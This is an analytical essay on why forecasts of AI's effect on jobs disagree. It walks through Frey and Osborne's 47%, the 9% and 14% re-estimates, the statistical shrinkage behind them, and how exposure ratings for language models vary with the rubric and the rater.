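# Combining forecasts of AI's effect on jobs when the forecasts measure different things

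## What does a figure for "automatable jobs" measure?

Figures for "automatable jobs" estimate how much of a country's paid work machines could do. Economists, consultancies, government agencies and artificial intelligence (AI) companies publish them, usually as one percentage, and policymakers and journalists read them as a guide to what AI will do to employment. The reasoning behind them predates today's AI. In 1960 the economist Herbert Simon predicted that routine jobs would decline, because computers are good at work that follows explicit rules (Osborne and Frey, 2018, *Automation and the future of work*). In 2003 David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane showed that jobs heavy in routine tasks had been disappearing since 1980. Frey and Osborne (2013) extended this approach to machine learning and mobile robots in *The Future of Employment*, which put 47% of US jobs at high risk of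 automation.

Other estimates followed. The RSA, a British charity, compared four: 47%, 30%, 9% and 5%. Averaging them would be a form of pooling, the statistical term for combining several forecasts. Pooling assumes that the forecasts concern the same thing, and these four do not.

### Tasks, jobs and what machines could do to them

A task is one activity within a job, such as reconciling accounts. Autor defines it as "a unit of work activity that produces output", a definition the research group Epoch AI quotes in its review of automation predictions. Most researchers take their lists of tasks from O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a free database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. Its *Task Statements* file lists a cardiologist's tasks, which include calculating valve areas from blood flow, answering patients' questions about their health and giving emergency care in a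 cardiac arrest. Researchers look at tasks because software might do the calculation very well and still be no use in the emergency.

A job is one worker's position. An occupation is the class of jobs that share a title, though their tasks can differ. The RSA gives the example of a shop assistant at Selfridges, a department store, who spends more time persuading customers than one at Tesco, a supermarket. Both belong to the same occupation and share one official description. The sources do not always distinguish between the two words. O*NET OnLine, the database's public website, offers data on 923 occupations that represent "over 55,000 jobs", which must mean job titles, since Americans hold about 150 million positions.

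O*NET's August 2026 release contains 18,838 task statements, each tied to exactly one occupation. A task counts as "core" if it has a relevance rating of at least 67% and a mean importance rating of at least 3.0, and as "supplemental" otherwise. Researchers can therefore get different shares from the same judgements, depending on whether they count every task or only core tasks. Workers and occupational experts supply the ratings, which staff update in batches. The August release brought new task ratings for 205 occupations, according to the program's news page, *What's New?* (2026).

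Exposure is the degree to which AI could do a job's tasks or speed them up, whether or not anyone uses it that way. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) sorts occupations into four levels of exposure. The agency warns that the categories rank occupations only against one another, do not estimate adoption or how many workers AI will replace, and do not separate work that AI takes over from work that AI helps with. Occupations in the same category can also have opposite job projections. TechInformed, a technology news site, picked out two occupations from the "very high" category. The agency expects customer service jobs to fall by 5%, or 141,800, by 2035, and web developer jobs to grow by nearly 4%.

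Exposure scores are also not measurements. *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research*, from the think tank Equitable Growth, calls them conjecture because nobody can yet check them against evidence.

Automatability is a narrower idea: a score from 0 to 1 for how far machines could technically do a job. Frey and Osborne meant the score as the probability that machines could do the whole occupation, while the RSA, explaining later studies, treats it as the share of a job's tasks that machines could do. Suppose ten jobs all score 0.8. If the score is a probability, we should expect machines to be able to do eight of the jobs entirely. If it is a share of tasks, machines could do 80% of the tasks in each job but could not do any of the jobs entirely. In both cases, a study that counts jobs scoring above 0.7 as high risk would report that 100% of these jobs are at high risk.

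Adoption, the actual use of a technology in production, can come decades after the technology becomes technically possible. Electricity took more than 30 years to spread, according to *Agents, robots, and us*, a McKinsey Global Institute report by Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues (2025).

Displacement is the loss of people's work to machines, before any new demand offsets it. Most readers take a percentage of "jobs at risk" to mean displacement, though the researchers who calculate these percentages repeatedly warn against that reading. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The risk of automation for jobs in OECD countries*, the source of the 9%, write that their figure should not be equated with expected employment losses, because firms adopt technology slowly, workers switch tasks and new technology also creates jobs.

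### Ten jobs, many headlines

Imagine an economy of ten workers, each with ten tasks that take equal time. An expert goes through the hundred tasks and finds that machines could do 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 9 of the tasks in the ten jobs. Even if everyone accepts these judgements, a newspaper could report several different figures. It could say that machines can do 40% of all tasks, or that AI will affect 90% of jobs, because only one job has no automatable task. It could also say that machines can do more than half of the work in 30% of jobs, namely those with 6, 7 and 9 automatable tasks, or that machines can't fully automate any job.

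The figures of 90%, 30% and 0% are threshold shares, meaning each is the percentage of jobs whose score is above a chosen cut-off. Small differences in wording change them. Replacing "more than half" with "at least half" raises the 30% to 40%, because one job has exactly five automatable tasks. A cut-off of "70% or more" lowers the 30% to 20%.

The figure also depends on how tasks are weighted. If each automatable task takes half as long as each of the others, machines could do 40% of tasks but only 25% of work hours. If instead all tasks take the same time, but the worker with nine automatable tasks earns three times as much as each colleague, the automatable share of the wage bill is 48%.

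Scoring occupations instead of individual jobs can raise or lower the threshold share, because everyone with the same title gets the average score. Suppose the workers with 3 and 9 automatable tasks share a title. Both then score 6, so both are above one half, and the threshold share rises from 30% to 40%. If the worker with 9 instead shares a title with the worker with 1, both score 5, so neither is above one half, and the share falls to 20%.

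The figures so far measure only what machines could do. If machines were cheaper than people at only 25 of the forty automatable tasks, and employers had so far automated ten, then 25% and 10% could also be headline figures. None of these numbers is a count of lost jobs. If one employer automated all forty tasks and regrouped the remaining sixty into full-time jobs, six people could do them. Four of the ten workers would then be out of a job, even though no job was fully automatable.

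The same thing happens with real data. The 5% in the RSA's list, from a 2017 McKinsey analysis, is the share of occupations that machines could automate completely. The other studies set the threshold at 70%, and the RSA notes that McKinsey's model gives around 30% of jobs at that threshold. McKinsey's 2025 report also contains several figures to choose from. Yee and colleagues estimate that existing technology could automate 57% of US work hours, with 44 points from software "agents" and 13 from robots. That is their later, more cautious scenario, and the early one gives 65%. They also place about 40% of US jobs in the occupations with the highest potential for automation, and about a third in occupations that would remain mostly human.

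### The target quantity

These headlines are all correct, but each reports a different quantity. What an estimate is meant to measure is called its target quantity, or "estimand" in statistics. To identify the target quantity of an automation figure, a reader needs to know the outcome, unit, cut-off, population and date, and whether the figure accounts for cost and adoption.

The outcome that a figure for "automatable jobs" measures is what machines do, or could do, to the work. Epoch AI separates full automation of a task from partial automation, which makes the worker faster, and from deskilling, which lets a less skilled worker do the task. It finds that much of the literature does not carefully distinguish among them. The distinction matters because a tool that doubles a lawyer's speed and a tool that replaces the lawyer can get the same score on a scale of "susceptibility".

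The unit is what the percentage is a share of: tasks, hours, wages, jobs or occupations. It can differ from what the researchers scored. Frey and Osborne's 47% is a share of jobs, but they scored occupations and then counted the people in them. Arntz and colleagues scored individual jobs.

The choice of cut-off alone can change the figure a great deal. Frey and Osborne labelled jobs with scores above 70% "high risk" and those between 30% and 70% "medium". A later OECD study also used a 70% cut-off and found 14% of jobs above it, far fewer than Frey and Osborne's 47%. But it found a further 32% of jobs between 50% and 70%. With a cut-off of 50%, its headline figure would have been 46%, but the apparent agreement with Frey and Osborne would have been spurious because the two studies would have used different cut-offs.

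The figures also cover different countries. The 47% in the RSA's list is for the United States and the 30% is for Britain. The consultancy PwC, which produced the 30%, put the US at 38%. Arntz and colleagues cite studies that applied Frey and Osborne's occupational scores to other countries and arrived at about 35% for Finland and 59% for Germany. Because those studies gave each occupation the same score everywhere, the whole difference comes from the mix of occupations.

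A figure can have three dates: the date of the technology it considers, the date of its workforce data, and the date by which some change is expected. Authors often leave out the last, and readers fill it in. Frey and Osborne wrote of "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". Arntz and colleagues restated this as the next 10 to 20 years, and the RSA as "by 2030". In 2018 Osborne and Frey objected that their study "wasn't even a prediction". Their calculation indeed has no timescale, but the phrase about a decade or two invited the misreading. The technology date can also be a problem. Some of the scores behind the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2026 categories are based on what AI could do by mid-2023 at the latest, so they were about three years old when the agency published the categories.

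Finally, estimates differ in whether they account for cost and adoption. Arntz and colleagues point out that in the 2003 model of Autor, Levy and Murnane, firms replace people with machines only when it pays, whereas Frey and Osborne asked only whether it was technically possible. *The AI jobs transition framework*, an OpenAI report (Richmond, 2026), puts 18% of US jobs at higher short-term risk of automation. That figure leaves out highly exposed jobs where the law or the nature of the service requires a person, and those where lower prices should bring in enough new demand to keep people employed. Richmond stresses that the report's categories are still not forecasts of job losses.

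Few estimates measure actual use of AI. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo Global Management, Edlich and Slok (2026) used records of what people do with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. They estimate that 5.8 million US workers are in occupations where use is already high. That is a little under 4% of American jobs, but they could match only 321 occupations to the usage data, so the percentage can't safely be compared with one that covers the whole workforce.

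According to Epoch AI, a complete prediction would answer questions such as when AI will raise productivity by a given percentage on a given task. Its reviewers concluded that no existing method could answer this kind of question.

The table below classifies six estimates by these features. One of them, from a 2025 study led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), counts wages. The study found that the skills of current AI tools overlap with work worth 11.7% of the US wage bill, or about $1.2 trillion a year (reported in Space Daily, 2026, *A 2025 MIT-led study mapped 32,000 skills across 923 occupations*).

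| Estimate | Figure | Outcome and unit | Cut-off | Population | Date | Cost or adoption? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne (2013) | 47% | Jobs that machines could do, scored by occupation | Score above 0.7 | US | Workforce of 2010; no fixed horizon | Neither |
| Arntz and colleagues (2016) | 9% | Jobs that machines could do, scored job by job | Score above 0.7 | 21 OECD countries | No fixed horizon | Neither |
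| Yee and colleagues (2025) | 57% | Work hours that machines could take over | None | US, paid work | 2024 | Neither |
| MIT-led study (2025), in Space Daily | 11.7% | Wages for work that overlaps with AI's skills | None | US | AI tools of 2025 | Neither |
| Richmond (2026) | 18% | Jobs at higher risk of automation, scored by occupation | High exposure, weak need for a person, too little new demand | US | Short term, from 2026 | Response of demand to lower prices; not adoption |
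| Edlich and Slok (2026) | 5.8 million | Workers in occupations with high AI use | Usage index of 0.5 or more | US, 321 occupations | Usage data to 2025 | Adoption |

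## How did the same expert judgements give both 47% and 9% of jobs?

The 47% and the 9% both count jobs that machines could technically do, use a cut-off of 0.7, leave out cost, and start from the same expert judgements. Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine learning researchers in Oxford to judge which of 70 occupations machines could take over, then used the answers to score every occupation. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn related those scores to what individual workers do in their jobs, and found only 9% of US workers above the cut-off. (The average for their 21 OECD countries is also 9%.) People with the same job title do different work, which is the usual explanation for the gap, but the choice of statistical model probably explains more of it.

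### Seventy labels and 702 occupations

*The Future of Employment* starts from the 2010 version of O*NET, which covered 903 occupations. Frey and Osborne merged these into the broader categories for which the US government publishes employment figures, and dropped the ones without data. That left 702 occupations with 138 million jobs, about 97% of US employment.

Then came the labels. Frey, Osborne and the researchers read the task lists and job descriptions of 70 occupations. For each one they asked whether state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could do the tasks, given enough data. An occupation got a 1 only if they thought machines could do all of its tasks, and otherwise a 0. They kept to the occupations they felt surest about. Cashiers, loan officers and taxi drivers are among the 37 that got a 1, and dentists, clergy and fashion designers are among the 33 that got a 0. (Some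 later papers mention 70 experts. Seventy is the number of occupations, and Frey and Osborne's account of the labelling mentions only "a group of ML researchers".)

To score the other 632 occupations, they needed a rule that links an occupation's features to its label. As features, they picked nine O*NET ratings of what they called engineering bottlenecks, abilities that machines still lacked. Three ratings cover perception and manipulation (finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces), two cover creativity (originality and fine arts), and four cover social intelligence (social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others). Most of the ratings record the level of ability a job demands. For manual dexterity, O*NET's example of a low level is screwing in a light bulb, and its example of a high level is open-heart surgery.

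Frey and Osborne then used a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to estimate the probability that an unlabelled occupation should be labelled 1. The classifier gives each occupation a hidden number *f* and converts it into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*f*)). An *f* of 0 becomes 0.5, an *f* of 2 becomes 0.88, and the cut-off of 0.7 corresponds to an *f* of about 0.85. In ordinary logistic regression, *f* is a weighted sum of the nine ratings. Frey and Osborne used a more flexible method, a Gaussian process, in which *f* can follow any smooth curve, so one rating may matter only when another is high. Occupations with similar ratings get similar probabilities, and an occupation unlike any labelled one gets a probability close to one half.

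Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on a random half of the labels and predicting the other half, repeating this a hundred times. Its AUC was 0.894, which means that if one picks an occupation labelled 1 and an occupation labelled 0 at random, the classifier gives the first a higher score about 89% of the time. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.827. Frey and Osborne concluded that their judgements were consistently related to the O*NET ratings. The test supports that conclusion, but it doesn't show that the judgements were correct, because the same people's opinions supplied both the training labels and the labels used to check the predictions.

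Finally they scored all 702 occupations, including the 70 they had already labelled. They treated each label as a noisy measurement of something not yet known, so the classifier's score could differ from it. Waiters went from a label of 0 to a score of 0.94, and surveyors from 1 to 0.38. Seven of the 37 occupations labelled 1 scored below the 0.7 cut-off, and delivery drivers missed it by 0.01. Occupations above the cut-off held 47% of jobs, or about 65 million. Another 33% of jobs were in occupations that scored below 0.3, and 19% were in between. About four jobs in five therefore had a score near one end of the scale or the other.

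One of the highest scores, 0.98, went to bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks. Nobody at the workshop had labelled that occupation.

### From job titles to workers

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn used the bookkeepers to argue against the whole approach. In a separate American survey with detailed occupation codes, only 24% of these clerks did their job without group work or face-to-face contact. Among retail salespeople, whom Frey and Osborne scored at 0.92, only 4% did. If machines are bad at dealing with people, as Frey and Osborne themselves assumed, then most of these jobs include something machines can't do.

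The example is persuasive but incomplete. Some of a bookkeeper's meetings exist only because other people do the work around theirs, and those meetings might disappear along with the job. When Frey and Osborne labelled occupations, they tried to allow for this by considering whether employers could simplify a task enough for a machine to do it.

The bookkeepers are only an example. *The risk of automation for jobs in OECD countries* gets the 9% from a regression on the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC), which asks workers how often they do tasks such as selling, persuading or using their hands, and tests their reading and arithmetic. The US data record only broad occupational groups, so several of Frey and Osborne's scores could belong to the same worker. The researchers gave each worker all the candidate scores, with equal weights, and fitted a model that predicts the score from the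 worker's tasks, education, income, employer and other characteristics. Then they raised the weights of the candidate scores closest to the model's prediction, refitted the model, and repeated these two steps until the weights settled.

The fractional model works much like logistic regression, except that the outcome can be any number between 0 and 1, such as 0.98, rather than only a yes or a no. Its predictions always stay between 0 and 1. Jobs that need more education, cooperation or influence over other people scored lower, while jobs that involve more selling, exchanging information or using one's fingers and hands scored higher.

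Each worker's final score is the model's prediction. Only 9% of US workers scored 0.7 or more, and the scores at both ends of the distribution had moved towards the middle. The researchers then applied the same coefficients to workers in the other countries, assuming that the same tasks carry the same score everywhere. The high-risk share ranged from 6% in Korea and Estonia to 12% in Germany and Austria.

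Differences in workers' tasks account for only part of the fall from 47% to 9%. When Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2017), in *Revisiting the Risk of Automation*, scored whole occupations on the survey data, they got 38%, so the first nine points were presumably lost in the move to a different sample with broader occupation codes. They attribute the remaining fall, from 38% to 9%, to the variety of tasks within occupations. *No need for automation angst but automation policies*, from the German think tank Das Progressive Zentrum, offers the intuitive reason that workers seem to specialise in different niches of their profession that machines can't fill.

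The 9% estimate relies on Frey and Osborne's labels, since its regression uses their scores as the outcome and adds no new expert judgements. If Frey and Osborne were wrong about cashiers, the mistake affects both figures. Averaging the 9% with the 47% would therefore count the same evidence twice.

### A probability or a degree?

The score also means different things in the two studies. Frey and Osborne's score is a probability, but Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn explain their method by saying that a job is more exposed when a larger share of its tasks can be automated, so their score is closer to a degree of exposure.

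If a job has 50 tasks and machines can do 49 of them, the job's degree of automatability is 98%, but it gets a label of 0 under the rule from the Oxford workshop.

Brandes and Wattenhofer (2016), in *Opening the Frey/Osborne Black Box*, point out that calling a job 87% automatable could mean that every task is 87% automatable, or that machines can do 87% of the tasks completely and the rest not at all. They chose to treat a job's score as the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by time. They then used a linear program (a method for finding the best solution under a set of constraints) to find task scores that reproduce Frey and Osborne's job scores while keeping the scores of similar tasks in different jobs as close together as possible.

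The results show that the degree reading often doesn't make sense. Nearly all tasks scored either 0 or 1. For judges, whom Frey and Osborne scored at 0.40, "Write decisions on cases" got a 1, while researching legal issues and writing opinions on them got a 0. It is hard to imagine a machine that could do one and not the other. Application software developers and computer programmers share many tasks, but they scored 0.04 and 0.48, so the linear program had to give nearly identical tasks opposite scores.

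Brandes and Wattenhofer also removed each job in turn and estimated its score from similar tasks in other jobs. For more than half of the jobs, the estimate was within 20 percentage points of Frey and Osborne's score, but some differed widely. The score for compensation and benefits managers fell from 96% to 9.1%, and the score for supervisors of production workers rose from 1.6% to 83%. Brandes and Wattenhofer prefer their own figure for the managers, and think the truth about the supervisors lies somewhere between the two. Their check assumes that jobs with similar tasks should have similar scores, so it can't prove either number. But it shows how much an individual score depends on the method, even when the total looks stable.

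### Why the high-risk group emptied

Suppose Frey and Osborne's score for an occupation were the average of the scores of the jobs in it. Bookkeepers' average would then be 0.98. Scores can't exceed 1, so if more than 7% of bookkeepers scored 0.7 or below, the average would be below 0.98 even if all the others scored 1. At least 93% would therefore have to score above 0.7, and scoring bookkeepers individually would leave nearly all of them in the high-risk group, despite the variety in their jobs.

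So variety alone can't move the bookkeepers out of the group. They leave only if the regression lowers their average score.

Regressions do this routinely. Imagine 32 workers, half with a score of 0.9 and half with a score of 0.1. Each answers one survey question, about whether they often work face to face with other people. Sixteen say no, of whom eleven have a score of 0.9 and five have 0.1. The other sixteen say yes, of whom five have a score of 0.9 and eleven have 0.1. A model that uses only these answers will predict each group's average score, which is 0.65 for the workers who said no and 0.35 for those who said yes.

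The average over all 32 workers is still 0.5, but the share scoring above 0.7 has fallen from 50% before the regression to zero. The predictions have shrunk towards the middle because the survey question is only a weak guide to the scores, not because machines have become less capable.

The effect of shrinkage on the headline share depends on the cut-off. At a cut-off of 0.5, the share is 50% before and after shrinkage. At 0.3, it rises from 50% to 100%. Frey and Osborne chose 0.7, well above the middle of the scale, where shrinkage empties the group above the cut-off.

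In ordinary linear regression, the spread (standard deviation) of the predictions equals the spread of the original scores multiplied by the correlation between the two. In the example, the correlation is 0.375, so the spread falls from 0.4 to 0.15. A vaguer questionnaire would predict the scores less well, so the predictions would be less spread out and fewer jobs would count as high risk.

The predictions contain no error. If all one knows about a worker is that she rarely deals with people, 0.65 is the best guess of her score. Researchers get the wrong share when they count best guesses above a cut-off as if they were actual scores. They could instead calculate each worker's chance of scoring above 0.7, which in the example is 11 in 16 for those who said no and 5 in 16 for those who said yes. These chances average 50%, the correct share.

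### New experts, three models

*The future of employment revisited* (Lorenz, Stephany and Kluge, 2023) provides a rough test of how much this matters in practice, because it kept its own set of expert judgements fixed and changed only the model.

A survey in Austria in the winter of 2017–18 covered 35 people, 21 of them academics and machine learning experts and 14 from companies. For each of about a hundred common occupations, they answered yes or no to whether technology would replace its characteristic tasks "to a significant degree within the next 10 years". This was a looser question than the one in Oxford, which concerned all tasks and had no date. Bookkeeping clerks again ranked near the top, with 93% of the experts saying yes.

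The researchers matched the experts' answers to the PIAAC survey, fitted their models on German workers, whose occupation codes are detailed enough, and predicted scores for Austrian workers. Their yes/no model is a logistic regression on the occupations where at least 75% of the experts agreed. Their fractional model uses the percentage of experts who said yes, for all occupations. They also ran the fractional model using each occupation's median tasks instead of each worker's own, as if everyone with the same title did the same work. The share of Austrian jobs scoring above 0.7 was as follows.

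| | Median tasks of the occupation | Each worker's own tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no model | Not reported | 45% |
| Fractional model | 20% | 12% |

Changing only the model lowers the share by 33 points, from 45% to 12%. Changing only the tasks lowers it by 8 points, from 20% to 12%. The step from 45% to 20% changes both, because the 45% already uses each worker's own tasks and the 20% does not. We therefore can't split the 33-point fall into 25 points for the model and 8 for individual tasks.

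Dividing the whole fall between the tasks and the model would require the missing figure. If it were 50%, the total fall would be 38 points. If we bring in individual tasks first, they explain 5 points and the model explains 33. If we change the model first, it explains 30 points and the tasks explain 8. Neither order is more correct, but the model explains more than the tasks in both as long as the missing figure is between 28% and 78%. It would be odd if the figure were outside that range.

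Even the 8 points may partly reflect shrinkage rather than task variety. The experts gave one verdict per occupation, so differences between two workers with the same title can't help to predict it. In the regression those differences act as noise, which flattens the slopes of the predictors. If half of the variation in some task lies within occupations, this noise halves the variance of the predictions in a simple linear regression on that task alone.

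The yes/no model was also fitted to fewer workers than the fractional model, 868 against 1,658, because it leaves out every occupation on which the experts were split. Lorenz and colleagues therefore tried other inclusion rules. With a simple majority in place of the 75% rule, practically every occupation gets a label, and the yes/no model's share drops to 24%. With a 90% rule, which keeps only the clearest cases, the share rises to 57%.

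Bringing back the disputed occupations accounts for 21 of the 33 points (45% to 24%), and replacing majority verdicts with the actual percentages of experts accounts for the other 12 (24% to 12%). The choice of which occupations to train on therefore had the largest effect on the result. Frey and Osborne made the same kind of choice when they labelled only the occupations they were sure about. They did it to reduce the risk of bias, but a classifier trained only on clear cases will tend to classify other occupations as clear cases too. If American data behave like German and Austrian data, a good part of the 47% comes from that choice.

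Another reason to be wary of the 45% is that the yes/no model has 69 coefficients, while the 868 workers share the labels of only 45 occupations. A model with so many coefficients and so few distinct labels can fit its examples too closely and make overconfident predictions for other workers.

Lorenz and colleagues lean towards 12% as the better figure because the fractional model's predictions correlated better with the experts' opinions in data held back from the fitting (0.68, against slightly above 0.6). I think this argument fails because each model had a different outcome to predict, and because a correlation doesn't change when all the predictions shrink towards the middle by the same proportion. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 correlate with any outcome exactly as well as scores of 0.65 and 0.35. The test can show whether a model puts occupations in the right order, but it can't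 settle the dispute, which is about how many lie above 0.7.

### The OECD's 14% and Frey's reply

The OECD study that found 14% of jobs above 0.7 also used the Oxford judgements. In *Automation, skills use and training*, Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018) wanted to stay closer to the original than Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn had. They used Canadian survey data because those have detailed occupation codes (Quintini 2019, slides for *Automation, Skills Use and Training*). This let them find workers in the occupations the Oxford group had labelled and estimate how the labels related to these workers' answers about the same kinds of bottleneck. They then used that relationship to score workers in 32 countries. For the United States, the high-risk share was about 10%.

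The 14% comes to over 66 million workers across those 32 countries, according to IZA World of Labor's *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* (2018). A press summary on the blog beSpacific gives 210 million because it also counts jobs with a probability of automation between 0.5 and 0.7.

Nedelkoska and Quintini started from yes/no labels on confident cases, as Frey and Osborne did, but still got a small high-risk group, which complicates the lesson from Austria. So yes/no labels produce a large group only if the predictors also separate the occupations labelled yes from those labelled no well. A few survey questions about bottlenecks probably do this less sharply than O*NET's expert ratings or the 69 coefficients of the Austrian model, and where the separation is poor, the scores stay near the middle.

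Other low estimates add some support. Pouliakas (2018), in *Determinants of Automation Risk in the EU Labour Market*, used a different survey with more detailed job descriptions and found about 14% of EU workers at very high risk, so a quirk of the PIAAC questionnaire probably doesn't explain the low figures. But he built on the same family of methods, so his result could have shrunk for the same reasons. The most independent support comes from Katharina Dengler and Britta Matthes, who found 15% for Germany in 2015 by counting the routine tasks in each occupation, without using the Oxford labels. Frey and Osborne would answer that machines had already moved beyond routine tasks, which was the starting point of their paper.

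Seven years after the study appeared, Frey defended the 47% to the New Statesman, calling it "the most methodologically solid prediction out there". He said the OECD had used the Oxford training data and blamed the difference in results on variation within occupations, but "they don't show a single plot or figure" to prove it.

Falck, Guo and colleagues (2024) later measured that variation in *Training, Automation, and Wages*. They scored the automation risk of more than 90,000 workers in 37 countries by weighting each worker's tasks with susceptibilities derived from Frey and Osborne. Within a typical occupation, the scores had a standard deviation of about 17 points. That figure was the same with more detailed occupation codes, so the variation does not come only from grouping different occupations together. Scores overlapped even between occupations at opposite ends of the risk scale.

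Frey's critics were right on this point, but some of the variation may be noise, because workers report their own tasks and two people with identical jobs can fill in a questionnaire differently. A narrower version of Frey's complaint still holds, because showing that scores vary within occupations does not show that this variation explains the drop from 47% to 10%.

Across the countries Falck and colleagues studied, the average score is 46% and the overall standard deviation is about 19 points. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 10% of workers would score above 70%. That is close to the low estimates, but a reader who hears "10% of jobs are at high risk" would be unlikely to guess that the average worker's score is nearly one half.

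The dispute showed that a single score for an occupation describes the jobs in it poorly, a limitation Frey and Osborne had already acknowledged. It did not establish that 9% is right and 47% is wrong. The 47% is probably too high even for the question it was meant to answer, because it is based on the clearest cases and on a rule that every task must be automatable, which few real jobs satisfy. The 9% is probably too low as an estimate of the share of jobs with high scores, because predictions from a survey can't reach extreme values as often as the scores they predict. Neither study contains evidence on what happened to jobs afterwards, which is needed to show whether the scores are any good.

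When Lorenz and colleagues switched from the yes/no model to the fractional one, the estimated share of jobs that machines could do changed, but the ranking of broad occupational groups did not. Clerical workers stayed at the top and professionals near the bottom. A forecaster can therefore learn more from these studies about which jobs machines could do sooner than about how many they could do.

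That order, however, is only as reliable as the experts' view of what is hard to automate, and in 2013 they thought that work requiring originality was safe. Writers and software developers both scored 0.04 in *The Future of Employment*. A later OECD study, *What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate*, rated individual skills and abilities instead of whole occupations, and found that AI and robotics could by then automate several high-level cognitive skills. It also concluded that even the jobs at highest risk would not disappear completely, so the Oxford rule would have given each of them a 0.

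## Why do ratings of exposure to language models disagree?

The jobs that looked safest in Frey and Osborne's 2013 ranking now tend to look the most exposed to large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. *Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2025) scored British jobs for their exposure to generative AI, and the scores had a rank correlation of −0.58 with Frey and Osborne's probabilities.

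Researchers had to start again, and they now rate individual tasks, often using an AI model to do the rating. Their results differ as much as the older ones did because the researchers define exposure differently, use different raters and consider AI systems from different dates.

### With or without added software

The standard rubric comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023) by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI. Raters judge whether access to an LLM would at least halve the time a person needs for a task without lowering the quality. Quality counts as equal if the person who receives the work would not notice or care that an LLM had helped.

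A task gets the label E1 if an LLM alone is enough, used as anyone can use it through ChatGPT. It gets E2 if halving the time would take additional software built on top of the LLM. Everything else is E0. (Tasks that need image capabilities have a label of their own, E3, but the researchers merged it with E2 in their analysis.)

An occupation's score depends on how much an E2 task counts. Eloundou and colleagues report three scores, alpha, beta and zeta, which count an E2 task as 0, 0.5 and 1 exposed tasks. (Later papers use the name gamma for zeta.) Take an occupation with ten equally important tasks, of which one is E1, six are E2 and three are E0. Its alpha is 0.1, its beta is 0.4 and its zeta is 0.7, so the occupation is mostly exposed only under zeta.

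| Score | Credit for E1 | Credit for E2 | Average occupation, human raters | Average occupation, GPT-4 as rater | Occupations at 50% or more, human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 1 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 2.3% |
| Beta | 1 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 21.6% |
| Zeta | 1 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 47.3% |

A shorter version of *GPTs are GPTs*, published in *Science* in 2024, counts jobs instead of occupations. Its abstract, reprinted on the research organisation GovAI's page for the paper, gives the share of jobs with over half their tasks affected as 1.8% for LLMs with simple interfaces. With current and likely future software, the share is just over 46%. Both figures use the same raters and labels.

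Eloundou and colleagues use the beta score by default, but it is the hardest of their scores to interpret. A beta of 0.5 can mean that an LLM alone speeds up half of the tasks in a job, or that it speeds up none of them on its own but would speed up all of them with additional software. The preprint's finding that 19% of US workers have at least half of their tasks exposed uses beta, so it mixes the two cases.

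Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) argue in *Who Counts as Exposed?* that no data can settle how much credit a speed-up should get if the software for it doesn't exist yet. They had seven AI models re-rate O\*NET's tasks and adjusted the results to fit actual use of Claude. The number of exposed workers is higher under their index than under the 2023 scores if only E1 tasks count, but lower if E2 tasks also get half credit.

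Henseke and colleagues estimated the weight from British workers' reports of their own AI use. For their main rater it was about 0.33, with a standard error of 0.13, so one half is still plausible. But this is the weight that best matches use in 2023–24. Someone asking about 2030 would have good reason to give more weight to software that had not been built by 2023–24.

The size of the time saving required to count as exposure is also a choice, and Eloundou and colleagues call their 50% "somewhat arbitrary". Henseke and colleagues used 25%. When they raised it to 50% and left the rest of the prompt unchanged, the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 fell from 29% to 4%. The order of the jobs hardly changed (rank correlation 0.91).

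*AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues, 2026) defines exposure as the share of a task's content that current AI could perform, without reference to time. It reports that the International Labour Organization scores tasks from 0 to 1 with the help of worker surveys and expert panels, while another recent index runs from 0 to 10. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses the categories from *GPTs are GPTs* to estimate automation. It finds that AI could perform only about 1% of US jobs entirely, without significant human oversight, and that 29% of jobs have no potential for automation. The 1% and the 46% come from the same research project and do not contradict each other.

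### The same tasks, different raters

Eloundou and colleagues had both people and an early version of GPT-4 rate exposure. The people were the researchers and annotators who had reviewed the output of OpenAI's models, so they knew LLMs better than they knew most of the occupations. They mainly rated broad work activities, usually without knowing which occupations these belonged to. For example, gambling cage workers and online merchants both "execute sales or other financial transactions", but cage workers cash cheques in person and online merchants confirm orders by email. GPT-4 rated individual tasks and was given the occupation for each one.

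People and GPT-4 gave similar ratings on average, as the table shows, but they agreed less on individual tasks. On whether an LLM alone is enough, they gave the same answer for 80.8% of tasks. But each said yes to only about 15% of tasks, and two raters who said yes at random that often would agree on about 75%. The correlation between their answers was only 0.22, though it rose to 0.65 when E2 tasks got full credit.

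Most later studies leave out the people and use newer models. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave the 2023 rubric and identical task descriptions to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. Agreement on the labels was as low as 57%, and the highest mean exposure was 3.6 times the lowest. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, an article from Yin's own university, gives the figures. Depending on the model, AI could affect 14% to 51% of the average job's tasks, and 3% to 51% of occupations are at high risk. (Yin's opinion piece, IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), gives 14% to 51% as a share of occupations, but the other accounts give it as mean exposure.)

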